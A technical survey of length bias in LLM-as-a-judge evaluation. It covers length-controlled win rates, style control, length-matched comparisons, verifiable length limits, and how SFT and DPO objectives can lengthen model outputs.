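# Length bias in LLM judges and judge-trained models, and whether chain-of-thought training causes longer outputs

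## Judges, reasoning and three kinds of length

Length bias is a judge's preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. The judge here is a large language model (LLM) that assesses other language models' answers. Researchers who use these judges also observe length growth, an increase in a model's output length that training causes. The two often occur together, and researchers disagree about why. One possible explanation is training on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before reaching a conclusion.

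### What a judge does

A judge either scores one answer or compares two and chooses the better (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). Scores might run from 1 to 10, and comparisons sometimes allow a tie. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the two formats can contradict each other, since a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 but not prefer the first when it compares them directly. The paper also divides a judge's output into a result (the score or the choice), an explanation, and feedback for improving the answer. Ranking models requires only the result, but a judge can also write a long explanation.

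Laboratories adopted LLM judges because the alternatives had obvious defects. Expert human assessment is expensive, hard to scale and not very consistent. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a text shares with a reference text, which works badly for tasks with many good answers, such as writing a story. An LLM judge is cheap enough to run on thousands of answers, and its scores can still reflect their meaning.

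Judges are also attractive for training because they are economical. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of specialised evaluators to demand for scalable evaluation, both during training and when the finished system is in use. Nvidia's report on one of its open models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes using judges to filter training data by removing simulated conversations in which a participant acts against its assigned goals, and responses that follow an instruction only superficially. Other developers have a judge pick the better of two responses and train on its choices. A judge model is a model with extra training to act as a judge. The policy is the model whose answers a judge assesses or whose answers training is meant to improve. A judge's bias towards long answers makes its model rankings less accurate, and if the judge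 labels training data, the policy may learn to write more.

A preference for longer answers is not always clearly a mistake. Gu and colleagues reproduce one scoring instruction that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as factors for the judge to consider. Detail takes words, so a judge that follows this instruction should give some longer answers a higher mark. This is why the definition of length bias includes a qualification about quality, and it is much of the reason the bias is hard to measure.

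### How models learn to answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Researchers usually count length in tokens, though some count words or characters. A model first learns to predict tokens from a very large body of text, and further training then teaches it to answer requests. Three methods of further training matter here.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses written by people or a stronger model. Each training step makes the next token of an example slightly more probable, given the tokens before it. This procedure doesn't separate content from style, so the model can also learn the examples' layout and typical length. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as the stage that teaches formatting and prepares the model to follow instructions.

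Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model from before DPO as the baseline. The pairs don't record why one response was chosen. If most of the chosen responses happen to be longer, the model can learn to write longer responses as readily as it learns to write more accurate ones.

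In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like those that earned high rewards. The reward can come from a program that checks a mathematical result, from a reward model (a network trained to predict which response people would prefer), or from a judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes RL with a judge. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares each response with its two neighbours in a ring. This takes 16 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

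Many current models keep their chain of thought in a marked block, called the reasoning trace, which developers usually remove before a judge scores the answer. The remaining text, which the user or the judge reads, is the visible answer. Users of *Nemotron 3 Nano* can switch the trace off because its developers removed the traces from a random 10% of the training examples. A trace can run to thousands of tokens before a one-line visible answer, so a report that a model's "output" grew is of little use unless it specifies which part. The distinction also matters when identifying causes. The Indian-language model's developers hide the reasoning from the judge and put a separate term for reasoning length into the reward, so any preference the judge has for long answers cannot directly reward a long trace.

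Chain of thought can also appear inside the visible answer, where it is harder to tell from padding and a word count can't separate the two. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) distinguishes intermediate reasoning, which contains at least one step toward the answer that the question does not state, from extra text such as a preamble or a restatement of the question. Two raters who sorted answers by these definitions agreed on 82% of them, and most of their disagreements were over whether an answer contained intermediate reasoning or only extra text.

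### Three lengths in one example

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A gives a method in 20 words. Answer B gives the same method in 120 words, with a paragraph on why wine stains and a closing summary. A judge model reads both, writes 200 words of comparison and chooses B. Someone later asks the same model how long to boil an egg. It replies in 90 words, with a heading for each consideration and a conclusion, although it would have used 15 words before it was trained as a judge.

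The example contains three quantities:

- the length of the answers the judge reads (20 and 120 words)
- the length of the judge's own written reasoning (200 words)
- the length of the visible answer that the trained model gives to an ordinary request (90 words, up from 15)

Length bias concerns only the answers the judge reads. One can test for it by checking whether the judge would still choose B if the extra 100 words added nothing of value. Length growth concerns the judge's own reasoning and the reply about the egg, and measuring it in either case requires knowing what the model wrote before training.

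These lengths can vary independently. A judge may reason at great length and then choose the shorter answer, or choose the longer one with no written reasoning. *JudgeLRM* (2025) trained judge models by RL and measured the judge's own output, finding that both its thinking and its responses lengthened during training. When the paper added a small bonus for reasoning chains of more than 120 tokens, with a penalty for hitting the maximum length, judging results fell by about 3%. That is decent evidence against rewarding a judge for writing more, but it doesn't show whether the judge prefers long answers or how the model would answer the question about the egg.

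### The claim

The claim under examination is that SFT on step-by-step judgments teaches a model a habit of detailed analysis, which carries over to its ordinary answers and hurts its results when an evaluation controls for length. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a plausible starting point for this claim. Its judge model, RISE-Judge, learned what the paper calls "the format of step-by-step analysis" through SFT, and the paper credits judge training with improving the model's general abilities. If a benefit can carry over from judging to ordinary conversation, a habit of writing at length might too. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) supports the part about harm, as it found that RISE-Judge scored below a general-purpose model of the same family on tests of instruction-following and open-ended chat.

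This argument depends on several propositions, and it fails if any of them is false. First, SFT has to instil the habit. The habit then has to survive later training and appear in replies to people who never asked for a verdict, which is far from certain, since a judging prompt with two labelled answers looks very different from an ordinary question. The replies have to become longer as a result. Finally, the length itself has to lower the score on a measure such as the length-controlled win rate, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes as an estimate of the win rate if both answers had the same length. A model that had lost some skill at following instructions would also score worse, even if its replies stayed the same length.

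The claim also applies only to judge models, not to every model that a judge helps to train. A policy trained on a judge's verdicts typically receives only the choices, not the analysis behind them. If such a policy's answers get longer, it cannot have copied the length from the judge's step-by-step reasoning.

### Four explanations and what they predict

**Imitation of reasoning examples.** On this account, models write long outputs because they were trained on long examples. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) demonstrates this accidentally. Its developers fine-tuned their model on data meant to teach it to stop reasoning at 20,000 tokens, but the rate of overlong traces on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. They suspect that long chains contain many openings such as "Alternatively", which lead to more reasoning, and that the model learned to write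 them more often. Imitation may also depend on the model and on when length is measured. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that weaker models tended to produce prolonged responses with little or no gain in accuracy, while in their main experiments length surged early in training and then fell back. Both studies used training examples with reasoning traces, so neither establishes whether imitation lengthens visible answers.

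**Judge preference.** A policy trained on the choices of a judge that favours longer answers will drift toward longer answers, whether or not it was trained on reasoning. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that DPO on preferences labelled by GPT-4o gave answers about 200 characters longer on average than DPO on preferences labelled by a simple rule about model size. It attributes the difference to GPT-4o's length bias, which probably passed into the policy.

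**Side effect of the objective.** The training objective itself may favour long outputs, even when neither the examples nor the judge does, because it adds up probabilities over tokens or spreads a reward across them. Some work therefore changes the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), for example, rescales rewards within each group of sampled responses and reports competitive scores with fewer tokens.

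**Useful extra content.** Longer answers may contain more of what readers want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that a GPT-4 judge preferred detailed answers to normal ones and normal ones to concise ones, but marked an answer down when they pasted three copies of it together. Lambert prints two answers to the same question from models of the same family, one after SFT and one after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO answer has similar information but more structure, formatting and words, and a reader could fairly call it either clearer or padded.

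Three interventions would help tell these explanations apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is correct and the rest of the training stays the same.

| Explanation | Remove the reasoning examples | Make the judge neutral to length | Change the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reasoning examples | Extra length disappears | Extra length stays | Extra length stays while the examples stay |
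| Judge preference | Extra length stays | Extra length disappears | Extra length stays while the judge's labels stay |
| Side effect of the objective | Extra length stays | Extra length stays | Extra length disappears |
| Useful extra content | Answers shorten only if they lose content, and quality falls with it | Extra length stays, because the judge still rewards the content | Answers shorten only at a cost in quality |

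The explanations can combine. A judge that scores detailed answers higher may select the examples for SFT, and the model then learns to write detailed answers by imitating them. Removing the examples would shorten the answers, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the judge did not contribute to their length.

Ren and colleagues made a version of their training data without reasoning traces but kept the step-by-step summary after each trace. That is a sensible way to study traces, but testing a claim about visible answers would also require removing the steps from the visible text, preferably by substituting equally long examples without reasoning. Otherwise the experiment removes reasoning and length together, and their effects can't be separated.

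An unbiased judge picks the correct answer whether it is the longer or the shorter one, so a test for length bias needs both kinds of case. A judge that simply favors short answers would look unbiased on the cases where the shorter answer is correct. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct long reasoning with incorrect short reasoning, and correct short reasoning with incorrect long reasoning. Its hardest cases pair a bare correct answer with a long, well-structured argument that is wrong.

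Changes to the objective are the easiest to misread. A length penalty will shorten outputs whatever made them long, so its success is poor evidence that the objective caused the length. The developers of the Indian-language model tried three ways to control the length of the reasoning trace. Rewarding the shortest trace drove reasoning to zero. A two-sided scheme, which pulled length toward a target, shortened the trace by 60% but lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, by more than 25 points. They settled on a one-sided penalty, which preserved the policy's quality as the judge measured it and did not pull the policy toward a set length. The loss on AIME suggests that much of the trace was useful, but none of the three results shows what made the traces long. To find that out, an experimenter would have to remove the objective's own dependence on length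 and leave the examples and labels unchanged.

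## How evaluations separate length from quality

To find out whether training improved a model's answers or only lengthened them, researchers need a score that separates length from quality. They use the term "length control" for three procedures. One estimates statistically what the score would be if the two answers being compared were equally long. Another compares only answers of similar length. The third puts a length limit in the prompt and fails any answer that exceeds it. A model can do well under one procedure and badly under another, so a claim that a model "does worse when length is controlled" is hard to interpret unless the procedure is named.

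### Adjusting the win rate

The best-known adjustment for length was added in 2024 to AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. AlpacaEval's developers did not originally correct for length, because the people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. After the test became a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could raise their win rates a lot just by writing more.

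Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of an outcome with two possible values. It predicts the judge's preference for model m over the baseline on instruction x:

P(m wins) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ₀) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ₀) · γₓ ]

The logistic function converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The formula adds up three terms:

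- **Model:** θₘ − θ₀ is the difference in general ability between the model and the baseline.
- **Length:** d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length sways the judge for this model. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each further increase in length matters less.
- **Instruction:** γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ₀ allows difficulty to affect the two models differently.

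To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets d to zero. The length term vanishes, and the average of the remaining predictions over all instructions is the adjusted score:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θₘ − θ₀) + (ψₘ − ψ₀) · γₓ ]

Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The total is 0.81, which the logistic function converts into a raw win rate of about 69%. Without the length term, the total is 0.2, which gives an adjusted win rate of about 55%. Length therefore accounts for roughly 14 of the model's 19 points above 50%. An answer two standard deviations longer would raise the raw rate only to about 73%, because tanh levels off. An answer one standard deviation shorter would lower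 it to about 40%, and the adjusted rate would still be 55%.

The adjusted figure behaves like an ordinary win rate. If the model and the baseline swap places, 55% becomes 45%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other coefficients, including the one for length, separately for each model. New entries therefore leave old scores unchanged.

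"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its adjustment for length by asking six models to be concise or to answer with as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% with the concise prompt to 64.3% with the detailed one, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This improvement is encouraging but not certain, since a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07. In the adjusted ranking, one version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places, and a small open model called Guanaco-13B fell 12.

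The same experiment bears on the claim that a habit of detailed analysis hurts judge models when an evaluation controls for length. With the detailed prompt, the length-controlled rate rose for five of the six models and fell by half a point for the sixth. So longer answers don't automatically lower this score, and a judge model whose score falls has probably become worse in some way other than length. This evidence is indirect, because a model asked to write more may add useful material that a model trained to be wordy would not.

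A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters each, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a high win rate at equal length, which raised the score from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a weak penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model term first. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

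The method remains in use. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same three-term regression to personalised answers.

### Style control on Arena-Hard

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. A judge writes its own solution to each prompt, then rates the evaluated model's answer against a baseline's on a five-point scale. It rates each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A Bradley–Terry model, which estimates competitors' strength from the results of paired contests, turns these ratings into scores.

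Style control adds features of the answers to that model, namely their length in tokens and their density of headers, bold text and lists. The predicted probability of a win changes from logistic(X·β) to logistic(X·β + Z·γ), where X records which models are competing, β their strengths, Z the differences in style and γ the effects of those differences. Each model's score then comes from β alone. Li and colleagues found that length had the largest effect of the style features.

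One method measures the length difference between two answers as a proportion, (A − B) / (A + B), before normalising it, where A and B are the answers' lengths in tokens. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula uses the raw difference, which is 20 tokens in both cases, so it would treat them alike even though one answer is twice as long as the other in the second case.

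Style control reduced the Pearson correlation between a model's score and its average answer length from 0.364 to 0.193, and the rank correlation from 0.125 to −0.025. These drops aren't enough to establish that the adjustment removes the right amount, because better models might write somewhat longer answers, in which case the correct correlation would be above zero. Agreement with human rankings is better evidence. After Li and colleagues applied style control to the human votes as well, confidence agreement, a measure of how often two rankings confidently put pairs of models in the same order, rose from 94.4% to 98.6%. However, this compares a corrected judge with human votes corrected in the same way.

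On Arena-Hard, asking Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, for as much detail as possible raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 39.8. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo also lost about four points each with style control. On AlpacaEval, by contrast, asking for detail usually raised the adjusted score. One possible reason is that Arena-Hard estimates a single length effect for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates one for each. A shared coefficient deducts the same amount for extra words whether or not a particular model uses them well. This is only a guess, because the benchmarks' prompts and formatting features also differ.

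Arena-Hard's second version has a built-in length feature. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used it to recalculate scores from the same answers and verdicts. A practical advantage of statistical adjustment is that anyone with the original verdicts can apply it afterwards with almost no extra work.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues' AdapAlpaca controls for length by comparing answers of similar length, without a regression formula. It replaces AlpacaEval's single reference answer with five GPT-4 answers, in bands of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. If the evaluated model writes 150 words, the judge compares its answer with the 0–200-word reference instead of an ordinary GPT-4 answer, which averages 363 words.

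The bands are wide, so a 20-word answer may still be compared with a 190-word one. The method also assumes that GPT-4 writes equally well at every length. If GPT-4 pads its 900-word answers to simple questions, a verbose model's answers will be compared with weak ones.

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to check how much of the benefit of DPO came from length. They compared Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. In the 70-billion-parameter version, DPO lengthened answers from 184 to 267 words and raised the win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. In the smallest version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained when answer lengths were matched, though the gains aren't strictly comparable because the two tests use different reference answers.

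A simpler approach keeps the original answers and discards pairs with very different lengths. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) used SFT to train six open models on medical questions with answers from a larger model. An LLM judge then compared each trained model with its original version on 516 clinical questions. Every trained model wrote longer answers than its original. The table shows the overall win rate and the win rate on questions where the two answers differed in length by no more than about 20–25%.

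| Model | Typical length relative to original | Win rate, all questions | Win rate, similar length | Questions with similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 1.20× | 89.1% | 85.8% | 88 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.27× | 73.1% | 69.8% | 217 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2.37× | 59.0% | 45.5% | 44 |
| Apertus-8B | 2.44× | 75.3% | 59.5% | 42 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.55× | 82.3% | 74.0% | 50 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 3.93× | 50.5% | 58.3% | 6 |

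Apertus-70B and Gemma-3-27B clearly improved for reasons other than length. Apertus-8B lost most of its advantage after matching and may have none left, since with only 42 questions the 95% interval runs from 46% to 74%. The matched result for EuroLLM-9B is too imprecise to be useful, because six questions produce an interval from 25% to 92%. Fewer pairs remain the more training lengthens the answers, so matching works worst where it is most needed. The remaining questions are also unusual, because on them the original model happened to write nearly as much as the trained one.

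The same judge preferred the trained Gemma model to MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version of the same model, in 58.8% of all comparisons and 56.9% of those between responses of similar length. For a different judge, the figures were 52.8% and 48.1%, so changing the judge shifted the results more than matching lengths did.

Researchers have instead tried keeping all the pairs and sorting them by which answer is longer. The length-balanced win rate averages a model's results on questions where its answer is longer than the baseline's and on questions where it is shorter. Dubois and colleagues found this metric easy to manipulate, as their truncation trick gained 40.8 points under it and 8.5 under their own method. Sorting is more useful for testing a judge when the correct answer is known. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy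 when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when it is shorter. A judge with accuracies of 80% and 60%, respectively, would have a bias of 20 points toward long answers.

Length matching is now also used in training, not just evaluation. *SERL* (2025) rewards a response based on how often it beats other responses to the same prompt, counting only comparisons where the two lengths are close enough. It also goes beyond matching by directly rewarding brevity, multiplying each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 90-word response that beats a 100-word one earns 1.11, while a 100-word response that beats a 90-word one earns 0.90.

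### Limits that a program can check

Unlike adjustment and matching, a hard length limit doesn't require a judge, because a program can count words. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test of this kind, IFEval, which has 541 prompts. Each prompt contains one or more instructions that a program can verify, such as writing the whole answer in JSON (a data format), avoiding commas or using a keyword three times.

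Only four of IFEval's 25 instruction types are in the length group. One sets the number of words, one sets the number of sentences, and two set the number of paragraphs, with one of those two also requiring a particular first word. The word and sentence instructions may say "at least", "around" or "at most", so a wordy model will satisfy some of them more easily than a concise model would.

The strict score is based on the answer exactly as the model wrote it. The loose score is based on eight versions, made with different combinations of removing the first line, the last line and the markers for bold or italic text, and the answer passes if any version complies. This stops a model from failing because it put asterisks around a required phrase, but it is too generous for length limits. If the limit is 100 words and the model writes a 12-word introductory line before a 95-word answer, the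 response fails the strict check at 107 words and passes the loose one at 95. Zhou and colleagues warn about this problem and treat the loose score as a supplement. They also report results both per instruction and per prompt, where a prompt counts as passed only if the model followed every instruction in it. GPT-4's strict scores in 2023 were 83.6% per instruction and 76.9% per prompt.

So few of IFEval's instructions limit length that a fall in a judge model's overall score is poor evidence that its answers became longer. Among the medical models, Apertus-70B's answers to clinical questions grew by about a fifth, and its IFEval score fell from 63.4% to 42.9%. OLMo-2-32B's answers became two and a half times as long, but its score rose from 69.3% to 71.9%. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained Apertus-70B on longer answers from a different model, it scored 49.7%, higher than with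 the shorter ones. Researchers who use IFEval to study length should report results for the "at most" instructions separately.

IFEval is still in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses it alongside IFBench, a newer and harder test with 58 types of constraint.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) combines a word limit with a judgment of quality. It argues that the right length is often undefined. For example, a request for information about a tennis player could call for three sentences or several pages. The paper therefore modifies AlpacaEval so that each of its 802 prompts begins with an instruction to answer in a certain number of words or less. The limit is the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave to the original prompt, and the tested model competes against that answer.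 A model that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a judge compares the two answers without seeing the limit.

One version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the length limit on 49.3% of the prompts and won 29.2% of its comparisons. Llama-3-70B broke it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. Since every violation counts as a loss, these figures imply that GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% of the comparisons in which it complied, and Llama about 43%. Llama scored higher overall because it obeyed the limit more often. That is a merit if users set limits, but the score should not be read as a ranking of quality at equal length.

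The violation rate also doesn't indicate how long a model's answers are when the prompt sets no limit. On the original prompts, which had no limit, Llama-3-8B averaged 303 words, more than GPT-4 Turbo's 277, but it broke the limits only 7% of the time when they were added. Training can reduce violations without shortening answers to prompts that have no limit. The paper's method copies preference pairs in which the longer answer won and adds a word limit between the two answers' lengths to each copy's prompt, so that the longer answer loses. After DPO on the original and modified pairs, Llama-2-70B broke the limit on 7.1% of prompts, compared with 65.8% after ordinary DPO. Without a limit, its answers averaged 220 words, compared with 211 after ordinary DPO.

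Models also miss length targets by writing too little. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested length instructions across several tasks and languages and found that models were generally unreliable at following them, especially when asked for long texts.

### Whether adjustment removes real quality

The main objection to statistical adjustment is that it can over-correct. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more that the reader needs, the regression will attribute some of that benefit to length, and setting the length term to zero will remove it. This should be common, since *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* notes that more informative answers are usually longer. In the worked example, length contributed 0.61 to the total. If half of that reflected useful content, the fair win rate would be about 62%, between the raw rate of 69% and the adjusted rate of 55%. The judge's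 verdicts alone can't show how much of the length effect reflects useful content.

Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the objection. They had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions with prompts that asked for concise answers, detailed answers, or answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. They measured how often the judge preferred these answers to ordinary GPT-4 answers, then compared those win rates with the votes of human raters.

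| Prompt | Human raters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw rate was always within about five points of the human votes, while the adjusted rate was 7 to 24 points away. In the last row, humans had a clear preference, but the adjusted rate showed a tie. AdapAlpaca's figures were within about one point of human votes on its own matched comparisons.

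This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the length-controlled rate to predict which answers people will choose. It is weaker evidence about quality, because human raters may also reward length itself, in which case the raw rate will agree with them because of a shared bias. AdapAlpaca's close agreement with human raters has a similar limitation, since the judge and the raters could agree when lengths match and both be wrong.

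Defenders of the adjustment can reply that it estimates something narrower than overall quality. Dubois and colleagues call it a "simplifying assumption" that one wants to compare models as if their answers had the same length. Someone choosing between two models may want that comparison, since one sentence in the prompt can make either model's answers more or less detailed. For this purpose, it's an advantage that GPT-4 prompted for more detail scores close to 50% against GPT-4 with its usual prompt. The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena also supports this reply, because an adjustment that mostly removed real quality should have made the ranking of models worse.

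The two results are compatible. The correlation measures how well the rates order 38 different models, while the human votes measure how strongly people prefer one version of a single model over another. An adjustment can lower the scores of all long-winded models too much and still leave the models in nearly the right order. The reply therefore justifies using length-controlled rates to rank models, but not treating the difference between the raw and adjusted rates as the exact amount of bias.

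The adjusted rate isn't fully independent of length either. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* varied the word limits in prompts to one model trained to obey them, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The paper describes this as a way to manipulate the score, but some of the change may reflect real differences in quality, since a strict limit can force a model to leave out something important.

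Judging an answer against specific criteria can show what the extra words contributed. HealthBench, a medical test, uses criteria that physicians wrote. After training, Apertus-70B's HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, and its answers grew from about 3,250 to 5,060 characters. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then subtracted 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and added points for shorter answers. This adjustment reduced the improvement from about 10 points to 4.6. For EuroLLM-22B, it turned a gain of 3.5 points into a loss of 3.3. Yet the largest gains across the trained models were in completeness, as one would expect if the longer answers met more of the physicians' criteria. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points in four of the six models, and the quality of communication fell in four. A fixed deduction for length penalizes added text equally whether it supplies a missing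 warning or makes that warning harder to find.

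## What the training objectives predict about output length

A language model ends its response by generating an end-of-sequence token, so output length depends on how probable that token is at each position. One can therefore derive from a training objective whether it tends to make outputs longer or shorter. Such derivations are evidence about causes, but they usually give only the direction of the effect, not its size.

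The simplest model of length gives the end token the same probability at every position. Halving that probability from 1/200 to 1/400 doubles the average response from 200 tokens to 400. The assumption is crude, since real models almost never stop in the middle of a sentence and usually stop after a conclusion, but it is good enough to compare training objectives.

### SFT copies the length of its examples

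For a prompt x and an example response y, the SFT loss is

SFT loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token of the response, including the end token. Yu and colleagues used this loss to train RISE-Judge. Their prompt contains the judging instructions and two answers, and the response contains the chain of thought followed by the verdict.

In SFT, a response of T tokens gives the model T − 1 examples of continuing and one of stopping. If the stopping probability is constant, the loss is lowest when that probability is 1/T or, for many responses, one divided by their average length. SFT therefore does not inherently favor longer or shorter outputs. The model learns to write responses about as long as those it was trained on, whether they are 50 tokens or 400.

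Long judgments therefore teach a model to write long judgments, but they don't necessarily lengthen its ordinary answers. Suppose the training data contain four judgments of 400 tokens for every chat answer of 150 tokens. The 4:1 ratio is roughly the one in RISE-Judge's data, but the lengths are invented. A model that conditions fully on the prompt learns two stopping probabilities, 1/400 for judging and 1/150 for chat, and its chat answers still average 150 tokens. A model that ignores the prompt learns only one, so its responses to both tasks average (4 × 400 + 150) / 5 = 350 tokens. A model that treats one chat request in ten as a judging task averages 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 400 = 175 tokens per chat answer.

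The imitation explanation therefore requires the model to condition incompletely on the prompt. The loss discourages this, since confusing the two tasks makes the training examples less probable, and the prompts are different enough to make the tasks easy to distinguish. Any carryover from judgments to chat would have to come from something the formula leaves out, such as parameters that both tasks share, too little training on chat, or requests unlike anything in the training data. Such carryover isn't implausible, because judgments supply 1,600 of every 1,750 training tokens in the example and so account for most of the changes to the shared parameters. But whether it adds 2 tokens or 200 can't be derived from theory and has to be measured in training experiments.

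RISE-Judge's chat examples could by themselves make its chat answers longer. Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a model without chat training, and took the chat examples from a proprietary dataset. If those examples were longer than the answers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat version of the model, RISE-Judge would write longer chat answers than the Instruct model even with perfect conditioning. A length difference between the two models would therefore be weak evidence that training on judgments caused it.

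Outputs can also grow because a model has become worse at stopping. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores each token. The Qwen3 student usually ended its responses with one end token, while the teacher gave a higher probability to a different one. Training therefore reduced the probability of the student's usual token at the end of a response from about 0.8 to nearly zero. The student rarely learned to use the teacher's token instead, because it gave that token a probability of around 10⁻¹¹ and so almost never sampled it. Many responses ran to the length limit, often repeating themselves after reaching a correct answer.

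Letting either token end a response did not help. Treating the two tokens as a single stopping action in the training signal removed much of the extra length, although a different model's responses grew again late in training for some other reason. SFT avoids this fault because its examples contain the end token the model should learn. Even so, a rise in length after training does not by itself show that a model has learned to analyse in more detail.

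### DPO can exploit a length gap

DPO compares a chosen response y_w with a rejected response y_l:

DPO loss = − log σ( β · log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, and σ is the logistic function. A smaller β lets the model move further from the copy. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, treat each of the two β terms as an "implicit reward" for a response. Since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm turns this reward into a sum:

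Implicit reward = β · Σₜ log [ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

A longer response has more terms in its sum, so when the chosen response is longer, training can lower the loss by making the model less likely to stop. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and the model's stopping probability at each token falls from 1/200 to 1/400. Each token that continues a response becomes slightly more probable, which adds about 0.0025 to its term. The end token becomes half as probable, but each response has exactly one, so that change cancels out. Because the chosen response has 100 more continuing tokens, its sum rises by 0.25 more than the rejected one's, or 0.025 when multiplied by a typical β of 0.1. The loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about why the chosen response was better. If the chosen response were shorter, the same change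 would raise the loss.

DPO has no target length in this simplified setting, unlike SFT, which stops changing the model's average length once it matches that of the examples. If the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, each further cut in the stopping probability lowers the DPO loss, so the model can end up writing more than either response in the pair.

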